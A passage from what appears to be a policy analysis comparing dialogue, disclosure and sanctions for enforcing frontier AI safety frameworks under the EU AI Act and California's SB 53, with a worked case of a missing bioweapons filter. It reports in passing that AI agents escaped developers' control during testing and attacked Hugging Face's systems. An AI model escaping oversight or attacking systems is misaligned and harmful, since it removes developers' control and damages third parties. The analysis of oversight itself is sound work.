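| Few companies | Good: officials can get to know each one | Mixed: easy to compare, hard to anonymise | Mixed: one case warns everyone, but withdrawing a major model hurts its users |
| Knowledge held inside them | Mixed: the cheapest way to ask, but answers are hard to check | Weak: the developer decides what to reveal | Weak, unless officials can test the model or an insider talks |
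| New models every few months | Good, if officials set deadlines | Good: a report comes with each model | Weak: cases outlast the models |
| Risk before release | Good: talks can start before courts settle the law | Weak: the public sees little of unreleased models | Uncertain: companies dispute whether the AI Act applies |
| Harm beyond any company's means | Good, if it leads to better safeguards in time | Weak: most potential victims cannot act on it | Good for missing safeguards, poor after a catastrophe |
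| Strong competition | Weak alone: companies cannot see what rivals have agreed | Good: companies can see what rivals do | Good, if rivals face the same rules |
| Political pressure | Mixed: provokes less anger, but can stall unseen | Fairly good: published facts are hard to withdraw | Weak: a fine invites retaliation |

### A small regulator for a small industry

Counts of the AI Office's safety staff in 2026 range from 36 to just over 40, out of more than 140 employees. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the lowest count in late July. The New York Times still put the team at about 40 at the end of September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

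That is roughly three safety specialists for each of the dozen or so frontier developers. They can talk to every developer regularly, but a serious technical evaluation could occupy much of the team. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said in July that the EU would expand its capacity to evaluate models and aimed to have the expanded capacity working by 2027. The Office therefore gained the power to test models before it had all the staff and equipment to do so.

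Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The Scientific Panel supplied questions for the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Experts can also run evaluations, but the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months when it judges their independence. This precaution is sensible but probably shrinks the pool of experts considerably, because people who know how to test frontier models have often learned by working with the companies that make them.

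Because the Office has few staff, people disagree about how it should use them. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet wanted it to concentrate on the few most capable developers. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against devoting all its resources to cyberattacks and loss of control, and said that "enforcement should not be headline-driven" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, hoped the Office would avoid "niche concerns" and follow the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms.

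Touzet and Lazaro Cabrera are partly answering different questions, since the Office could focus on a few companies and still examine their effects on discrimination or privacy. But officials who examine those effects have less time to check whether safeguards against severe risks exist. Safety frameworks mainly address severe risks, so Touzet's approach is the better use of a small team for enforcing them.

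### Who can see inside

The Commission's attempts to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws, showed how much the EU depended on the companies. By May 2026 it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The British AI Security Institute had already tested the model. OpenAI meanwhile offered the Commission access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

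LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson replied that the AI Office would make sure it got access to Mythos after August if necessary. By early July, European authorities had obtained restricted access through an Anthropic programme, after what Bertuzzi calls intense lobbying.

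Leading developers preferred to have the British institute test their models because it has no regulatory power, according to Bertuzzi. This supports the case for keeping testers separate from enforcers, since a company will show more to people who cannot fine it. But testers without regulatory power also cannot make the company fix what they find. A separate institute could pass serious findings to the regulator, though developers might then become as wary of it as they are of the AI Office.

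Even a regulator with full access would struggle to find rare failures by itself. Hardwareluxx reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three incidents. That is about one in every 47,000 runs. Hugging Face could reconstruct some 17,600 actions by the agents that attacked it, but victims can study only the activity that reaches their own systems.

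Virkkunen told journalists in November that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, according to ECO. Dialogue is the easiest way to ask a company to search its records. The threat of a fine for a misleading formal answer then gives the company a reason to search properly. Disclosure adds little at this stage, because a company cannot publish an incident it has not noticed.

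### Fast releases and unreleased models

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, offered GPT-5.5 Cyber to the Commission in May, and had GPT-5.6 Sol by July. An investigation that takes a year may therefore end with an order about a model that nobody uses any more. A fine still works because the company pays it, whichever model it sells by then.

Disclosure is better suited to this pace because California requires a new report with each model. Dialogue can also be quick enough if officials set deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's November questions in 18 days, although the Commission had taken months to ask them.

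A model can also be dangerous before its release. In October Virkkunen listed incidents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations had lost control of agents, according to Punto Informatico. Because these incidents happened during testing, customers could not have avoided them by reading a safety report.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Officials therefore have a reason to start asking about a model while the company is still building it. They can do this before a court decides how far the Act covers unreleased models, whereas a sanction would have to wait for that ruling.

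The EU's Code of Practice only partly closes this gap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers must complete the Code's full risk management process before major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model in the EU. But a model can escape weeks earlier, during the tests that feed into that process.

### Harm that no company could pay for

Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that the threat of damages deters a company less when the damages would exceed its assets. The company can lose only what it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

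Suppose a safeguard costs €300 million and lowers the chance of a €2 trillion disaster from 0.10 to 0.05 percent. It prevents €1 billion of harm on average, so it is worth the cost to society. But a developer worth €200 billion can lose at most that amount, so the safeguard saves the developer only 0.05 percent of it, or €100 million, on average. A company that cares only about money will not pay for it.

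A fine for leaving out the safeguard can change this result, because the authority can impose it before anyone is hurt and the company can afford it. If the fine is €600 million and the chance of paying it is *p*, the developer buys the safeguard when

*€100 million + p × €600 million ≥ €300 million*

or when *p* is at least one-third. A penalty for breaking a framework therefore does something that a lawsuit after a catastrophe cannot do, provided the framework requires the right safeguards.

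Real executives may be more careful than the company in this example, since a disaster could end their careers or kill people they know. But they may also underestimate the risk, particularly if admitting it would delay a profitable release.

Shavell argued that liability works better when companies understand a risk better than regulators do, and that safety rules work better when companies could not pay for the harm. Frontier AI meets both conditions. Self-written frameworks are a reasonable response because the company uses its knowledge to choose the safeguards and the state penalises it for leaving them out.

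### Competition and political pressure

European officials warn that fierce competition is pushing developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A private dialogue does little on its own to relieve this pressure, because a developer that agrees to delay a release cannot tell whether the AI Office has asked its rivals to do the same. As in the study of factories under the Clean Air Act, it would help if each developer knew that officials were watching its rivals just as closely.

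Competition sometimes helps the regulator. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look more cooperative than Anthropic when it offered the Commission access in May. According to an analysis that Uuk summarises, both companies were preparing to list their shares in the autumn, and such high stakes encourage risk-taking. But a listing would also expose them to shareholder lawsuits over false safety statements, which would make disclosure a stronger tool.

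The AI Office faces political pressure both for and against stronger enforcement. Irish MEP Michael McNamara told Bertuzzi the danger was that Washington would treat enforcement as "an attack on US commercial interests", as it had when the Commission enforced its digital markets rules. By October, according to Uuk, Voss was complaining that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not yet decided whether to regulate AI more heavily, because other countries might not follow.

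The EU also depends on the companies it supervises. European cybersecurity officials use Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, and Washington briefly restricted exports of the company's advanced models in the summer. Before imposing a severe sanction on an American developer, the Commission has to consider whether Europe could lose a tool it needs for defence.

The pressure may have eased slightly since the US midterm elections in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The Commission hopes this will make a global agreement on AI more likely. But President Trump can still threaten trade measures without waiting for Congress.

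Fines attract the most political attention and dialogue the least, though officials under pressure can also quietly abandon a dialogue. The Commission could partly protect itself from such pressure by publishing the timetable for a case in advance, so that people could see any delay that followed a threat from Washington.

### A missing safeguard two days before release

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU's Code and must follow SB 53 plans to release a model on Thursday. In its framework, the developer promised not to sell any model of this kind without a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. On Tuesday, an engineer discovers that the filter does not run on the version for business customers. Nobody outside the company knows about the problem.

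| Time | Dialogue | Disclosure | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | The AI Office can urge a delay if the company calls; California has no equivalent supervisor | Staff must correct the reports due at release in both places | An emergency order is possible in both places, but unlikely |
| 30 days | The AI Office can complete one round of questions and agree a repair | Outside testers may expose the missing filter; California requires reasons for any material change to the framework | Interim order in the EU; subpoena or court order in California |
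| One year | The Commission can make promised improvements binding | Lawsuits or official findings may reveal what happened | The EU may have opened proceedings and California may have sued, but a final penalty is unlikely |

In the first 48 hours, only the company can easily stop the release, and the law mostly helps the people inside it who want a delay. Signatories of the Code must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before the model goes on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. California's transparency report is due at or before release, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. If a draft of either report says the filter works, somebody has to correct it. If the engineer has reported the problem to the people responsible and the company publishes the statement anyway, it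 could hardly claim good faith.

However, SB 53 would let the company remove the filter requirement from its framework on Wednesday, release the model on Thursday, and wait up to 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. In the meantime, it would have to avoid misleading anyone about its compliance, which would be difficult while the old promise was still on its website. In the EU, the company would still have a duty to reduce the risk even if it changed its framework.

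The Commission could order the model kept off the market only if it had initial evidence that the company had broken the Act, and the company could argue that it had not broken the Act before Thursday. Two days is very little time to settle that dispute and draft an order, since the Office took about three weeks after gaining its powers to send its first requests for information.

California's Attorney General could ask a judge for a temporary order under the Unfair Competition Law, which also covers unlawful practices that a business has proposed but not yet begun. Judges can act within a day or two, but the Attorney General would probably need evidence from someone at the company, either a sworn statement or internal documents.

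Any outside action before Thursday therefore depends on someone reporting the problem, and the engineer's legal protection is weakest then. SB 53 protects certain risk staff who report that a developer "has violated" the law. There may be no violation before the release, so a protected report would have to rest on the law's other ground, a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. EU whistleblower law covers breaches that are very likely to happen as well as past ones, but many of the people who would know about a coming breach work in the United States.

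Outsiders are more likely to find a missing safeguard if the company releases the model, because any business customer can notice that the model answers questions it should refuse. A watchdog group complained about GPT-5.3-Codex within about a week of its release. Customers could not notice the absence of a safeguard that protects the model's weights or monitors its use inside the company.

Thirty days is enough for the AI Office to send a formal request, receive an answer and perhaps begin testing. It can appoint members of its Scientific Panel as evaluators without first advertising for experts. If the tests confirm that the filter is missing, the case for an interim order is much stronger than before the release. But the company will probably have repaired the filter by then, so the order will no longer be urgent. California could issue a subpoena within the thirty days, although in the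 Hugging Face case it took more than two months after the public announcement to do so.

A fine would probably take more than a year. Lawfare notes that none of the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act led to a fine in the first year, and X was fined more than two years after its duties began. California sued OpenAI four months after the break-in became public, but a judgment could take years. The most useful result within a year would be a binding commitment in the EU to have someone outside the release team check every required safeguard before each launch, because the commitment would also cover the next model.

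If the engineer tells no one outside the company and the team repairs the filter after three weeks, the authorities will probably never find out. Nobody was harmed, so there is no incident to report, and the lapse will not appear in California's yearly overview. From 2028, an Illinois auditor might find it in the company's records.
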